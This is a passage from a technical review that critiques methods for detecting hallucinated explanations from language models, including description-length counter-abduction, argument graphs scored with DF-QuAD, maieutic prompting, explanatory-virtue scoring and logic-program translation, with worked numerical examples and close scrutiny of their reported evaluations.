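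The program then looks for a hypothesis that would justify the claim, so that the source and the hypothesis together entail it. This is meant to protect reasonable inferences, which go beyond the source without being hallucinations. The combined score is

IG\*(c, S) = IG(c, S) + λL(H_c),

where H_c is the smallest hypothesis that does the job and λ sets how heavily its cost counts. Galitsky chooses λ between 0 and 1 on separate development data and then fixes it for a whole type of task, with higher values for medicine and law. He reports that changing it by 15 to 20% affects only borderline cases.

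The formula can't lower the score of a surprising but reasonable claim, as he wants it to. Suppose a claim has a divergence of 8 bits and λ is 0.5. With a modest 2-bit hypothesis the claim scores 9, and with an elaborate 12-bit hypothesis it scores 14. No hypothesis can bring the score below the original 8. To do that, the program would have to measure the divergence again with the hypothesis added to the source. If the 2-bit hypothesis raises the claim's probability to one half, the divergence falls to 1 bit and the claim scores 2. Another formula in the article does measure the divergence this way.

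The article also adds discourse weights to the penalty for a hypothesis. It multiplies the basic penalty by the weight of each unit the hypothesis is needed to explain, then adds the results. A 5-bit hypothesis that explains one satellite with a weight of 0.3 has a penalty of 1.5 bits. If it also explains a nucleus with a weight of 1.0, the penalty rises to 6.5 bits. Galitsky wants central claims to be hard to excuse, but this sum also penalises a hypothesis for explaining more, which usually counts in a hypothesis's favour.

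Finally, the program compares totals. For each hypothesis it computes

Score(H) = L(H) + Σᵢ wᵢL(unitᵢ | H),

where wᵢ is the weight of a unit and L(unitᵢ | H) is how many bits the unit still takes to state if the hypothesis is true.

### The gout example in numbers

Galitsky and Rybalov apply this to a four-unit explanation based on an error that GPT-5.1 made. They compare a standard medical hypothesis, that the patient has high uric acid and the usual risk factors, with the hypothesis that walking barefoot in cold seawater directly causes gout. They give the weights below but describe the costs only in words, such as "low" and "very high", so all the bit counts in this table are invented. The last column is a hypothesis they do not consider, in which the patient has the usual risk factors and cold water triggers his attacks.

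| | Weight | Usual risk factors | Cold seawater alone | Risk factors, with cold as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the hypothesis | | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| The patient likely has gout | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold seawater is the main cause | 0.8 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| He has a history of high uric acid | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| He often eats red meat and seafood | 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 15.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 |

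The medical hypothesis, which blames the usual risk factors, scores 4 + (1.0 × 1) + (0.8 × 12) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 15.6. Of that, 9.6 comes from the sentence about seawater, which the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Blaming the seawater alone removes this penalty but adds larger ones, because that theory is improbable and does not account for the uric acid or the diet. The medical hypothesis therefore has the lower score and is preferred, as Galitsky and Rybalov say it should be.

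The trigger hypothesis ranks above both. It keeps the usual causes and adds one assumption, scored at 7 bits in this table. If that assumption were scored at 9 bits, the trigger hypothesis would rank below the medical one. The ranking therefore depends on how improbable it is that cold can set off an attack in someone who already has high uric acid, which only medical evidence can settle.

The preprint goes too far in calling the link between gout and walking in cold water medically baseless. Gout attacks involve crystals of sodium urate in the joints. Urate dissolves less readily in cooler fluid, and textbooks often give this as one reason why gout is especially common in the toes. The mechanism GPT-5.1 described, in which cooling makes crystals form, therefore has some basis in chemistry. But that doesn't show that a walk in cold water cools a joint enough to start an attack, or that the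 walk is the main cause of the disease.

Galitsky's evidence against the link is a 2014 study by Neogi and colleagues, which found that recurrent gout attacks were most strongly associated with high temperature combined with low humidity. This counts against a general belief that cold weather brings on gout, but it does not test the effect of cold water on bare feet. Hot, dry air could raise the risk in one way and a chilled joint in another. The seawater claim is best described as unsupported, because nothing in the patient's history favours it and Galitsky does not supply the evidence needed to call it false.

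The article's other medical example has a similar gap. A patient with a history of gout reported inflammation in both elbows, fever, flu-like symptoms and high uric acid, and had tried colchicine, a gout drug. ChatGPT rated an immune-related arthritis as more likely, mainly because the inflammation was symmetrical. Galitsky calls this a hallucination because ChatGPT gave symmetry too much weight and the patient's history too little. He may be right, but he reports no test that confirms the diagnosis, such as a search for crystals in the joint fluid. Both hypotheses explain some of the symptoms, and scoring them in bits would not resolve the disagreement without figures for how often each disease causes this combination of symptoms.

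### A rule that rejects almost everything

In words, Galitsky describes counter-abduction as a contest: the program rejects an explanation when a rival hypothesis has a lower total cost. The formal rule is different. It computes two scores for each claim c:

- Score_base is the lowest total among all hypotheses when the program leaves c out of the text.
- Score_claim is the lowest total among the hypotheses that support c, with c included.

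The claim fails if Score_claim > Score_base.

This condition is nearly always true. For any hypothesis H, putting the claim back into the text adds w_c L(c | H) to the total. A number of bits cannot be negative, so the total stays the same or rises. Score_claim also takes its minimum over fewer hypotheses, because it considers only those that support the claim, and the minimum of a smaller set cannot be lower than the minimum of the full set. Hence

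Score_claim ≥ Score_base

for every claim. The two are equal only if one of the cheapest hypotheses for the rest of the text also supports the claim and makes it completely certain. Every other claim fails.

In the gout example, Score_base for the seawater claim is 4 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 6.0, and Score_claim is 14.6, so the program rejects the claim. If we remove the seawater sentence and test "The patient likely has gout", the usual risk factors give a total of 6.0 with the claim and 5.0 without it, so the program rejects this sensible diagnosis too. A diagnosis is an inference from the evidence and always leaves some doubt, so the rule rejects the kind of reasonable inference that the search for hypotheses is supposed to protect.

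The published article keeps the rule but also restates it in terms of divergence, so that a claim fails if its divergence stays above a threshold τ even with the best supporting hypothesis added to the source. That version could work, but Galitsky does not explain how he derives τ from Score_base. In the evaluation he defines a hallucination as a claim for which no hypothesis achieves a lower description length than the baseline. Taken literally, this definition covers every claim, because even a claim that is certain can at best equal the baseline. Yet he reports that the full system wrongly flags only 9% of correct items. The program that produced this figure must have used a margin or some other comparison, so its results are not evidence for the rule as printed.

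One of two obvious repairs is to require a minimum difference. The diagnosis raises the score by 1.0 bit and the seawater claim by 8.6, so any minimum between those values accepts the diagnosis and rejects the seawater claim. The theory doesn't determine this minimum, so someone would have to set it using labelled examples.

The other repair is to compare the hypotheses on the patient's facts alone. The model wrote the seawater sentence, so a hypothesis about the patient need not explain it. Leaving it out for both hypotheses gives 6.0 bits for the usual risk factors and 13.0 for the version with cold as the trigger. The extra assumption adds 7 bits and explains nothing that the patient reported.

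New evidence can also change this comparison. Suppose the patient has an attack on about one night in 64 and mentions that the pain began the night after he waded in the sea. If cold has no effect, the timing is a coincidence, which adds 6 bits to the total for the usual risk factors. If cold triggers an attack half the time, the timing adds 1 bit to the total for cold as a trigger. The totals become 12.0 and 14.0, so the usual risk factors are still the better explanation. If the same thing happens a second time, the totals become 18.0 and 15.0, and cold as a trigger is the better explanation.

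*Tackling LLM Hallucination with Abductive Reasoning* has a broader version of the same difficulty, because it defines a hallucination as an explanation from the model that fails to withstand its rivals. Under that definition, a false explanation doesn't count as a hallucination if nobody has thought of a better one, and a true explanation does count as one if a false rival scores better.

### An excuse for every claim

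Galitsky also writes that a claim is a hallucination if no admissible hypothesis can justify it. Some hypothesis can always justify a claim, because any claim follows from the assumption that it is true. The test therefore depends on which hypotheses the program may use and how heavily it penalizes them.

In abductive logic programming, the older technique that Galitsky builds on, a person writes down in advance the rules, the constraints and a list of statements that the program may assume. The program then looks for a set of these statements that entails the observation without breaking a constraint. In the article's sample program for gout, the only statement on the list is that the patient has gout. This prevents the program from inventing a theory about seawater to excuse a bad claim, but also from suggesting any other disease as a rival.

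A language model that writes the hypotheses has no such list. For answers based on retrieved documents, Galitsky and Rybalov propose prompting the model with "What missing assumption would make the reasoning valid?", which presupposes that such an assumption exists. The program scores each suggestion by adding up its consistency with the documents, the support that a search finds for it and its weight in the text, then keeps the highest-scoring one. The procedure as described sets no minimum score, so an assumption with no outside support can still be chosen if the others score lower.

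The Pushkin example includes an excuse of this sort. YandexGPT identified Pushkin's paternal grandmother as Maria Alekseyevna Ganibalkova, born Pushkina. His maternal grandmother was Maria Alekseyevna Hannibal, born Pushkina, and the Russian form of Hannibal begins with a G. Galitsky considers the hypothesis that Ganibalkova is an undocumented variant of the surname and rejects it because no record supports it. The hypothesis is wrong but not absurd, and a fluent model could make it sound better by mentioning inconsistent spelling in the eighteenth century. But a spelling variant would not explain why the answer places her on the wrong side of the family, so a program should test an excuse against every claim in the answer, not only the one it was written for.

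A more capable model makes this problem harder. A claim's score depends on the supporting hypothesis that assumes the least, and a wider search for hypotheses can lower that minimum but never raise it. Suppose an explanation cites a recall of the computer's power supply and a search finds no such recall. A weak model may generate nothing that reconciles the two. A stronger one may generate the hypothesis that the recall covered a single region and the manufacturer has since taken the notice down, which would account for the empty search. A more capable model also produces better rivals, so the outcome may depend on which side the program searches harder for. A fair check would give both sides the same number of attempts and get the weight of each assumption from a source other than the model that wrote it.

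Galitsky's tables do not report how often the system accepts a hypothesis that would excuse a false claim. One could measure this by giving the system claims already known to be false and recording, for each, the accepted hypothesis that assumes the least.

### Code lengths from web searches

Galitsky does take the costs from outside the model. He estimates them by counting search results, on the assumption that common statements are more probable. If f(q) is the number of pages that a search engine reports for a query q, then

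L(H) ≈ −log₂ f(H) and L(O | H) ≈ −log₂ [f(H, O) / f(H)],

where f(H, O) counts pages that mention both the hypothesis and the observation. The true formula for L(H) also includes the logarithm of the size of the search engine's index, which he leaves out because it is the same for every hypothesis.

Adding the two estimates gives

L(H) + L(O | H) ≈ −log₂ f(H) − log₂ f(H, O) + log₂ f(H) = −log₂ f(H, O).

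The number of bits assigned to the hypothesis cancels out. This removes the penalty for assuming too much, which was the reason for counting bits, though Galitsky presents it as a convenient simplification. The scoring then favors whichever hypothesis most often appears on the same page as the observation.

For gout this would probably give the right answer, because far more pages connect the disease with uric acid than with seawater. It fails when a misconception is more popular than the correct account. Many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled studies have found little sign of it. Suppose a million pages mention hyperactive children and sugar together, and 16,000 mention hyperactive children and the excitement of a party. Sugar would then lead by about 6 bits. Pages that debunk the belief would add to that lead, since they also mention sugar and hyperactive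 children together.

Galitsky calls the seawater story a widely circulating misconception and says the method targets explanations that are too easy, but those are the ones most likely to get short codes. He acknowledges part of this problem among the limitations, noting that search counts reflect misinformation and commercial duplication and that accurate but specialised hypotheses may get codes that are too long. He adds that the counts vary with time, place and device, and that a small change in wording can alter them greatly.

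Leaving out the size of the index causes another problem when the program adds a hypothesis's penalty to the divergence. A hypothesis with a million search results gets a penalty of about −20 bits, so a claim with a popular excuse could score lower than a claim that the source directly supports, which would reverse the intended order.

To show that rough estimates are good enough, Galitsky distorted the costs and measured how well the system without counter-abduction still found hallucinations, using F1, as Feng did. The system scored 0.80 with the original costs, 0.79 with random noise of up to 50%, and 0.78 when three levels (low, medium and high) replaced the costs. Shuffling the costs among the hypotheses in 30% of cases gave 0.77. Without any search for hypotheses, the system scored 0.71.

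He concludes that the method needs only a coarse signal, but the last two figures allow a less favourable reading. Searching for hypotheses and penalising their assumptions added 9 points, and shuffling the penalties in 30% of cases removed a third of that gain. That is about what one would expect if shuffled penalties were useless. More importantly, the shuffling was random, and none of these tests imitates a popular misconception, which shifts the penalties consistently in favour of the wrong explanation.

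### The evaluation

Galitsky tested the method on four sets of 200 to 300 items each. He made them from existing collections of general-knowledge questions (TruthfulQA), medical questions (MedQA and PubMedQA), sentence pairs with explanations (e-SNLI) and questions that require several facts (HotpotQA). Where a collection had no explanations, a language model wrote them. He then inserted errors into about 30 to 40% of the explanations. In some, he added a detail that contradicts known facts, such as a symptom that does not occur at the patient's age. In others, he removed the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect or turned a limited statement into a universal one, such as "X always causes Y".

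The F1 scores for four of the six systems he compared were as follows.

| Test set | Plain abductive logic programming | Divergence alone | Divergence with abduction | Counter-abduction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Several facts | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
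| Average | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The other two systems, abduction with probabilities and abduction with discourse weights, averaged 0.66 and 0.73. Adding counter-abduction raised the score by 5 to 7 points on every set and reduced the share of correct items that the system flagged from 14% to 9%. Galitsky also reports that it raised readers' trust. The article's best evidence that generating rivals helps is that the score improved by a similar amount on every set.

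Plain abductive logic programming, the starting point, scores 0.63, only slightly better than a program that flagged every item in these sets. That program would score 0.46 if 30% of the items contained an error and 0.57 if 40% did. Because errors are so common in these sets, the scores are also weak evidence of performance where errors are rare.

The way Galitsky inserted the errors also favours the method. In explanations of several sentences, he preferred to put them in the central units, which the program weights most heavily. He says real hallucinations often occur there, but a test built this way can't show whether the weighting helps in general. Some insertions may be easy to spot simply because they contain a word like "always". He also treats the unaltered explanations as correct, although a language model wrote some of them and may have made mistakes.

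A separate comparison set the method against other hallucination detectors on MathQA, a set of math word problems, using models from the GPT family. The full system had the highest F1 for finding faulty explanations, at 79.3 out of 100. A language model acting as judge scored 77.0, and Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately, scored 67.2. The judge did better on single claims, scoring 82.0 to the full system's 76.6. Divergence alone scored only 32.9 on explanations, less than half its average on the other four datasets, so how well it detects errors seems to depend heavily on the subject.

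The comparison included a subset meant to represent the cases the method targets. An item qualified if its answer was right, at least one claim used to support the answer lacked support, and the explanation was among the easiest 20 to 30% by length and structure. On this subset, the full system scored 52.4 and the best competitor, Chain-of-Verification, scored 52.6. These scores show no advantage for the full system, although Galitsky claims one in these cases.

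The scores on the subset may also be worse than they look. As he describes the selection, every item contains an error, so every flag is correct. If the score counts each item once, an F1 of 52.4 means the system caught about 36% of the errors, and flagging everything would have scored 100. One likely reason for the weak result is that the selection favours explanations that need only a small supporting hypothesis, which the cost term penalises only lightly.

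Galitsky cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The competing systems came from studies that used different data, prompts and versions of GPT, and most were designed to check claims. Adapting them to explanations and converting their output to a single probability may have put them at a disadvantage. He calls the results "contextual rather than definitive", and that should include the 2.3-point lead on explanations.

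The follow-up studies come from the same authors, so neither is an independent replication. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control* (Galitsky and Rybalov, 2026) applies counter-abduction to diagnosing faults in industrial plants. *Crossing the Chasm from LLM Hallucinations to Invention via Abduction* (Galitsky, 2026) uses abduction to repair flawed explanations and turn some of them into workable inventions, with a dataset compiled for the purpose. The *Entropy* article links to its code, but the two datasets it lists, on process control and patients' complaints, are not among the four behind the main results. Another group could still build similar sets from the public collections, but it would first have to decide which rejection rule to program.

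## Scoring rivals with argument graphs and logical constraints

A description length reduces an explanation to one number, which is hard to dispute without knowing where each bit came from. Several groups instead have the model set out its reasons as a graph, a tree or a list of rules, and a fixed procedure computes the verdict from them. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can look for the reason behind it, change that reason and rerun the procedure.

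### Supports, attacks and a fixed rule

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) scores opposing arguments about a single claim. The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or replies "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these, which makes seven statements including the claim. The model then rates how compelling each argument is, from 0 to 100%, and this rating is the argument's base score. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores, working inwards from the outermost arguments to the claim.

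DF-QuAD first merges all the attacks on a statement into one number. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the merged strength is

F = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are no attacks. It merges the supports in the same way. With v₀ as the statement's own base score, vₐ as the merged attacks and vₛ as the merged supports, the final strength σ is

σ = v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attacks are at least as strong, and

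σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supports are stronger.

Suppose the claim is "The power supply has failed", with a neutral base score of 0.5. One support, that supplies of this type often fail after three years, scores 0.8. Two attacks, that a loose cable would cause the same symptoms and that a broken power button would too, score 0.6 and 0.5. The attacks merge to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the support's score, so the claim stays at 0.5. Now suppose the model makes up a third attack, citing a nonexistent software update that disables the power button, and scores it 0.9. The attacks merge to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.98, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.41. The formula cannot correct for the false attack, because its only information about that attack is a score from the model that made it up.

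The formula also treats all attacks as independent. Three rewordings of the same attack, each with a strength of 0.6, combine to 0.94, so a model can weaken a claim by repeating one attack.

DF-QuAD is one of several possible rules, and the choice can matter. Freedman and colleagues also tried the quadratic energy model, which adds the supports, subtracts the attacks and feeds the difference E into h(E) = E² / (1 + E²). In the power-supply example, the original attacks outweigh the support by 0.3, and the claim drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.46. With the invented attack included, it drops to 0.20, half of what DF-QuAD gives. The two rules scored almost the same in their experiments, but the experiments could hardly have shown a difference, because with a neutral claim, one support and one attack, both rules pick the side with the higher score.

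### Arguments compared with a first guess

The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. Language models turned existing questions and answers into claims, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, the claims in StrategyClaim take several steps of reasoning to check, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The seven main models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, all long since superseded. The percentages below are averages of the published accuracies for these seven models. The last two rows use one support and one attack per claim.

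| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "true or false?" | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Asking for a confidence | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Arguments, claim starts at the model's confidence | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain of thought, which is fair for the last row. But that row differs from the second only in adding the arguments, which changes accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.2 points. Most of the accuracy comes from the model's first guess. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that its score depends only on the arguments, accuracy is 3 to 7 points lower than in the row that starts with the model's confidence.

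The formula helps explain this. If the model starts out 90% confident, the attack must outscore the support by at least 0.44 to bring the claim's score down to 0.5. A confident mistake is therefore corrected only when the attack scores much higher than the support. GPT-4o was tested only on MedClaim, where it scored 85% when asked directly, 83% when the arguments adjusted its own initial confidence, and 74% when they adjusted a neutral starting score.

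Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) found a similar pattern in a more recent test, reported in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash transcripts of debates and discussions from six collections and asked about the outcome, such as which side won or whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly, 65.7% with the argumentative method, and 64.6% when that method used a second layer of arguments. The method probably did worse partly because it asks the model for new arguments, although the transcripts already contain the ones that mattered.

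Han and colleagues designed a replacement in which the model generates arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the transcript. The claim's starting score comes from a separate "decision model", which returns probabilities for fixed options instead of text. This version reached 78.4% accuracy. The decision model alone reached 77.0%, so the speakers, arguments and DF-QuAD together added 1.4 points. Starting the claim at a neutral 0.5 instead lowered the accuracy. On the Supreme Court cases, a majority vote over five ordinary samples scored higher than the arguments, 83.6% against 81.0%.

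### Contesting a verdict

If arguments barely improve accuracy, the reason to use them is that people can inspect them. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false because it had scored an attack at 0.9. A reader who spots the fallacy in the attack can lower the score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. With a chain of thought, the same reader could only object in the conversation, with no guarantee that the verdict would change.

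They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. The same holds for adding arguments to either side. The claim's strength may not change at all, though. For example, if one attack already has a strength of 1, further attacks have no effect. The quadratic energy model satisfies a stricter version of this guarantee. Both versions hold even when the user is wrong, so a mistaken user can overturn a correct verdict just as easily. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) has since introduced an interactive system that recomputes its answer when users edit the graph.

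Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation, which is true of the last stage because the verdict follows from the listed arguments and scores by arithmetic that anyone can repeat. But the graph doesn't explain why the model gave an attack a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5, or why it wrote that attack and not another. If the score came from a hint in the prompt, the graph wouldn't show that. The method moves the unfaithful part of the explanation from the verdict to its inputs, where readers can at least question specific numbers.

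Several later projects try to improve those inputs. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence that could supply the scores, and *MArgE* (2025) pools arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, training models for the task instead of using existing ones unchanged. One model learns to score arguments and another to write them, and DF-QuAD supplies the training signal for both. The claim always starts at 0.5, so the first guess can no longer dominate, and the model may write any number of supports and attacks.

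This system also has a third verdict, "uncertain", for strengths between two thresholds. Strengths below the lower threshold mean "false", and those above the higher one mean "true". The balanced power-supply graph from before would count as uncertain, as it should. On two datasets with three possible labels, Freedman and colleagues report better results than earlier argumentative methods and results competitive with those of models that predict the label directly.

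During training, the argument writer's reward depends only on the claim's correct label and the strength that DF-QuAD computes. An invented attack on a false claim therefore receives the same reward as a true one if the scorer rates them equally strong. Training could improve the verdicts while making the arguments less reliable as explanations. Checking arguments against outside evidence would fix this, but they leave that to future work.

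### Trees of explanations and a solver

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method, checks whether a model's reasons agree with each other. It is named after Socrates' habit of questioning people until their beliefs contradicted one another. The program has the model complete both "True, because" and "False, because" for a given statement. It then asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, its view is at least stable, and Jung and colleagues call the explanation logically integral. If the model accepts both or rejects both, the program treats the explanation as a new statement and asks for reasons for and against it. It discards any branch that never reaches a logically integral explanation.

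Each surviving end point E gets a belief weight,

w(E) = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)],

where p(true | E) is the probability that the model calls E true. Each step from an explanation to the statement above it also gets a weight, which compares how likely the model is to write the explanation when told to argue for the given answer and when told to argue for the opposite. A standard program, a weighted MAX-SAT solver, then labels every statement true or false so that the total weight of the satisfied constraints is as large as possible.

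Take the statement Q, "A computer that stays dark must have a failed power supply." Suppose the tree contains these explanations, with invented weights in the table below:

- A, for "true": "Every light in a computer gets its power from the power supply."
- B, for "false": "Other faults can keep a computer dark."
- C, a reason for B: "A loose cable keeps a computer dark."

The model contradicts itself about B, so the program goes one level deeper and finds C. B has no belief weight because only end points have one.

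| Constraint | Weight | Best case with Q true | Best case with Q false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.4 | 0.4 | broken |
| If A, then Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C is true | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| If C, then B | 0.6 | broken | 0.6 |
| If B, then not Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Calling Q true means breaking the chain from C to "not Q" somewhere, and the cheapest place is the step worth 0.6. Calling Q false means giving up either A or the step from A to Q. A is cheaper, so the solver labels A false and keeps the step. ("If A, then Q" counts as satisfied whenever A is false.)

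The verdict on Q is correct, but the method puts the error in the wrong place. A is roughly true, and the error is in the step from A to Q, since the lights can also go out because no power reaches the supply. This doesn't matter for a method that only has to answer true or false, but the same method could mislead as a check on explanations, because it would flag A and pass the faulty inference.

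The best-scoring version partly fixes this. It replaces the weights on the steps with the predictions of a second, small model trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. If that model predicts that A does not imply Q, the bad step drops out of the tree. On Com2Sense, a set of common-sense statements, this change raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.5%. Having the language model argue for an assigned answer also helped, since accuracy fell to 68.4% when it wrote explanations without one.

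These results are from GPT-3 in 2022. On the same Com2Sense questions, a plain prompt scored 58.1% and self-consistency 61.4%. On CREAK, which tests facts about named people and things, maieutic prompting scored 85.2% and the next-best prompting method 75.4%. These gains are large, but GPT-3 often labeled both a statement and its negation true. Current models contradict themselves less, so a solver has fewer inconsistencies to correct. A model can also be consistently wrong. If it labels "sugar makes children hyperactive" true and the negation false, the claim will get a high weight even though it is false.

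Human raters also examined 100 of the answers, half of them wrong. For 42% of the wrong answers, every explanation the solver accepted was factually correct. Jung and colleagues attributed many of these cases to questions without a clear answer. Even so, true and mutually consistent explanations did not guarantee a correct answer.

### Scoring explanatory virtues

Harman's criteria for a good explanation, such as simplicity, were never precise enough to program. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, turned four qualities of a good explanation into measurements. They gave a model a question about cause or effect with two possible answers, had it write a chain of if-then steps for each answer, and scored both chains with these measurements.

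- Consistency: GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a solver tries to prove the answer from it.
- Parsimony: the program counts the steps in the proof, and also the nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question or answer, which they call concept drift.
- Coherence: a small model rates how strongly each "if" supports its "then", and the program averages the ratings.
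- Uncertainty: another small model rates how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "probably" or "might".

Explaining that a computer is dark because "a surge blew a capacitor behind the fuse" adds three nouns, while an explanation that mentions only the computer and its power supply adds none. Unlike a description length, this count ignores how improbable each addition is, so a ghost increases it as much as a cable does.

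The tests covered explanations by GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for 500 questions from each of two collections, COPA and E-CARE. Each question has two options, so guessing is right half the time. Consistency alone picked the right answer in only 51 to 55% of cases, because the models wrote valid proofs for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. Parsimony did better, at 53 to 67% when measured by proof length and 57 to 67% when measured by new nouns. Coherence reached 56 to 66%. Hedging was the strongest single predictor overall, at 56 to 70%, because the models used more cautious language when they had to defend the wrong answer.

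A regression on all the features was right in 70 to 77% of cases. Dalal and colleagues compare this with GPT-3.5 as a judge, which is a weak baseline because it was right in only 43 to 63%. The researchers themselves served as the human judges and scored 90 to 100%.

The failure of consistency matters for checks that use logic, because a valid argument can start from false premises. A model asked to defend a wrong answer supplied whatever premises the proof needed. Dalal and colleagues found that explanations for wrong answers took more steps and introduced more new concepts, which is why counting steps and new concepts helped.

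Hedging is a less dependable signal than its score suggests. It works only if the model's uncertainty shows in its wording, and a prompt that asks for a forceful case might remove the hedges. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the coherence score, which is an average, can hide one bad step. An explanation with three steps rated 0.95 and one rated 0.15 averages 0.75, so it beats one whose four steps all score 0.70. Using the lowest rating instead would reverse the order. None of the features checks whether the stated facts are true.

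Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which would make things clear if they were true, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that training pushes language models towards lovely explanations, because people reward text they find compelling. If so, a score for explanatory virtues partly measures what the model has learned to imitate.

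Such features may also be of little use for some choices between hypotheses. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight language models which of two hypotheses better explained the start and end of a short story. Seven of the models were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2. The hypotheses differed in length by at most one word, and Arthur argues that nothing in their form reveals the answer. People were right 78.8% of the time on average, but only 48.7% of the time on stories that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. Human review may therefore add least on the problems that models most often get wrong, though the study did not test whether written explanations would have helped the people or the models.

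### Translating explanations into logic programs

Galitsky, whose bit-counting method has much the same purpose, also checks explanations by turning them into rules. His *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* describes ValidArgLLM, which uses a language model to translate medical knowledge and a patient's complaint into a defeasible logic program. This contains strict rules that always hold and defeasible rules that stronger evidence can override. A solver works out which conclusions survive every counter-argument in the rules. If the solver's diagnosis differs from the one the model gave in words, ValidArgLLM flags a possible hallucination.

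The solver makes no mistakes in applying the rules, but the translation can. Galitsky's sample rules for joint pain illustrate this:

- Asymmetric joint inflammation and high uric acid indicate gout.
- Symmetric joint inflammation and fever indicate immune arthritis.
- Inflammation is asymmetric if it is not symmetric.
- With fever, prefer immune arthritis to gout.

The third rule can produce a false diagnosis because "not" in Prolog normally means "cannot be proved". A person with high uric acid and healthy joints has no provable symmetric inflammation, so the program infers asymmetric inflammation and then gout.

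The article's pneumonia example contains two more errors. One rule correctly lets a shadow on a chest X-ray support the diagnosis, but a later rule reverses this, so the program would infer a shadow from the diagnosis alone, even if no X-ray was taken. The diagnosis is also written as a strict fact with "Patient" capitalised. Prolog treats capitalised names as variables, so the line asserts that every patient has bacterial pneumonia. Galitsky makes the diagnosis strict because it is the main point of the text, but the check should test the diagnosis, and a strict fact needs no evidence.

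These rules are only illustrations, and the working program may use better ones. They show that such errors are easy to miss, since a solver would run all of these rules without reporting an error. Galitsky doesn't report how often the translation goes wrong.

Even a correct translation only reproduces the model's medical assumptions. In the article on counting bits, Galitsky described a patient with inflammation in both elbows, fever and high uric acid, and called ChatGPT's preference for immune arthritis a hallucination. The sample rules for ValidArgLLM give immune arthritis for the same patient and would confirm ChatGPT's answer. The two checks disagree because they use different medical knowledge, and logic alone can't establish which is right.

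The test of ValidArgLLM used three sets of 1,000 questions and answers, with an incompatible detail, such as a symptom that doesn't fit, inserted into half of the answers. GPT-5 alone reached F1 scores of 0.53 on general knowledge, 0.61 on medicine and 0.49 on sentence pairs. With ValidArgLLM, the scores rose to 0.72, 0.77 and 0.68. Giving more weight to central statements raised the first two scores to 0.78 and 0.80 but lowered the third to 0.67.

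When half the answers contain an error, a program that flags every answer scores 0.67. GPT-5 scored lower than that on all three sets, and ValidArgLLM exceeded 0.67 by at most 0.01 on sentence pairs. The medical result is a real improvement, but it would not hold in ordinary use. Galitsky puts the natural rate of hallucination in the source collections below 1%. The program could score 0.80 on a balanced set by catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 20% of correct answers. At those rates, if one answer in a hundred contained an error, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

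*A Discourse-based Tool Series for Logical Validation of LLMs* (Galitsky and Ilvovsky, 2026) extends the approach by adding plain, probabilistic and abductive logic programs to the defeasible kind. A second follow-up, *From Argumentation to Labeled Logic Program for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2026), combines several of these in one program. It reports that the program detects hallucinations better than older symbolic checkers and that its explanations helped people detect them too. Neither follow-up removes the need to check the translation. A useful test would take explanations that experts have already found correct and count how many the program rejects. A person would then read the rules behind each rejection to see whether the fault lay in the translation or in the medical knowledge.

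## Debate between assigned positions before a judge

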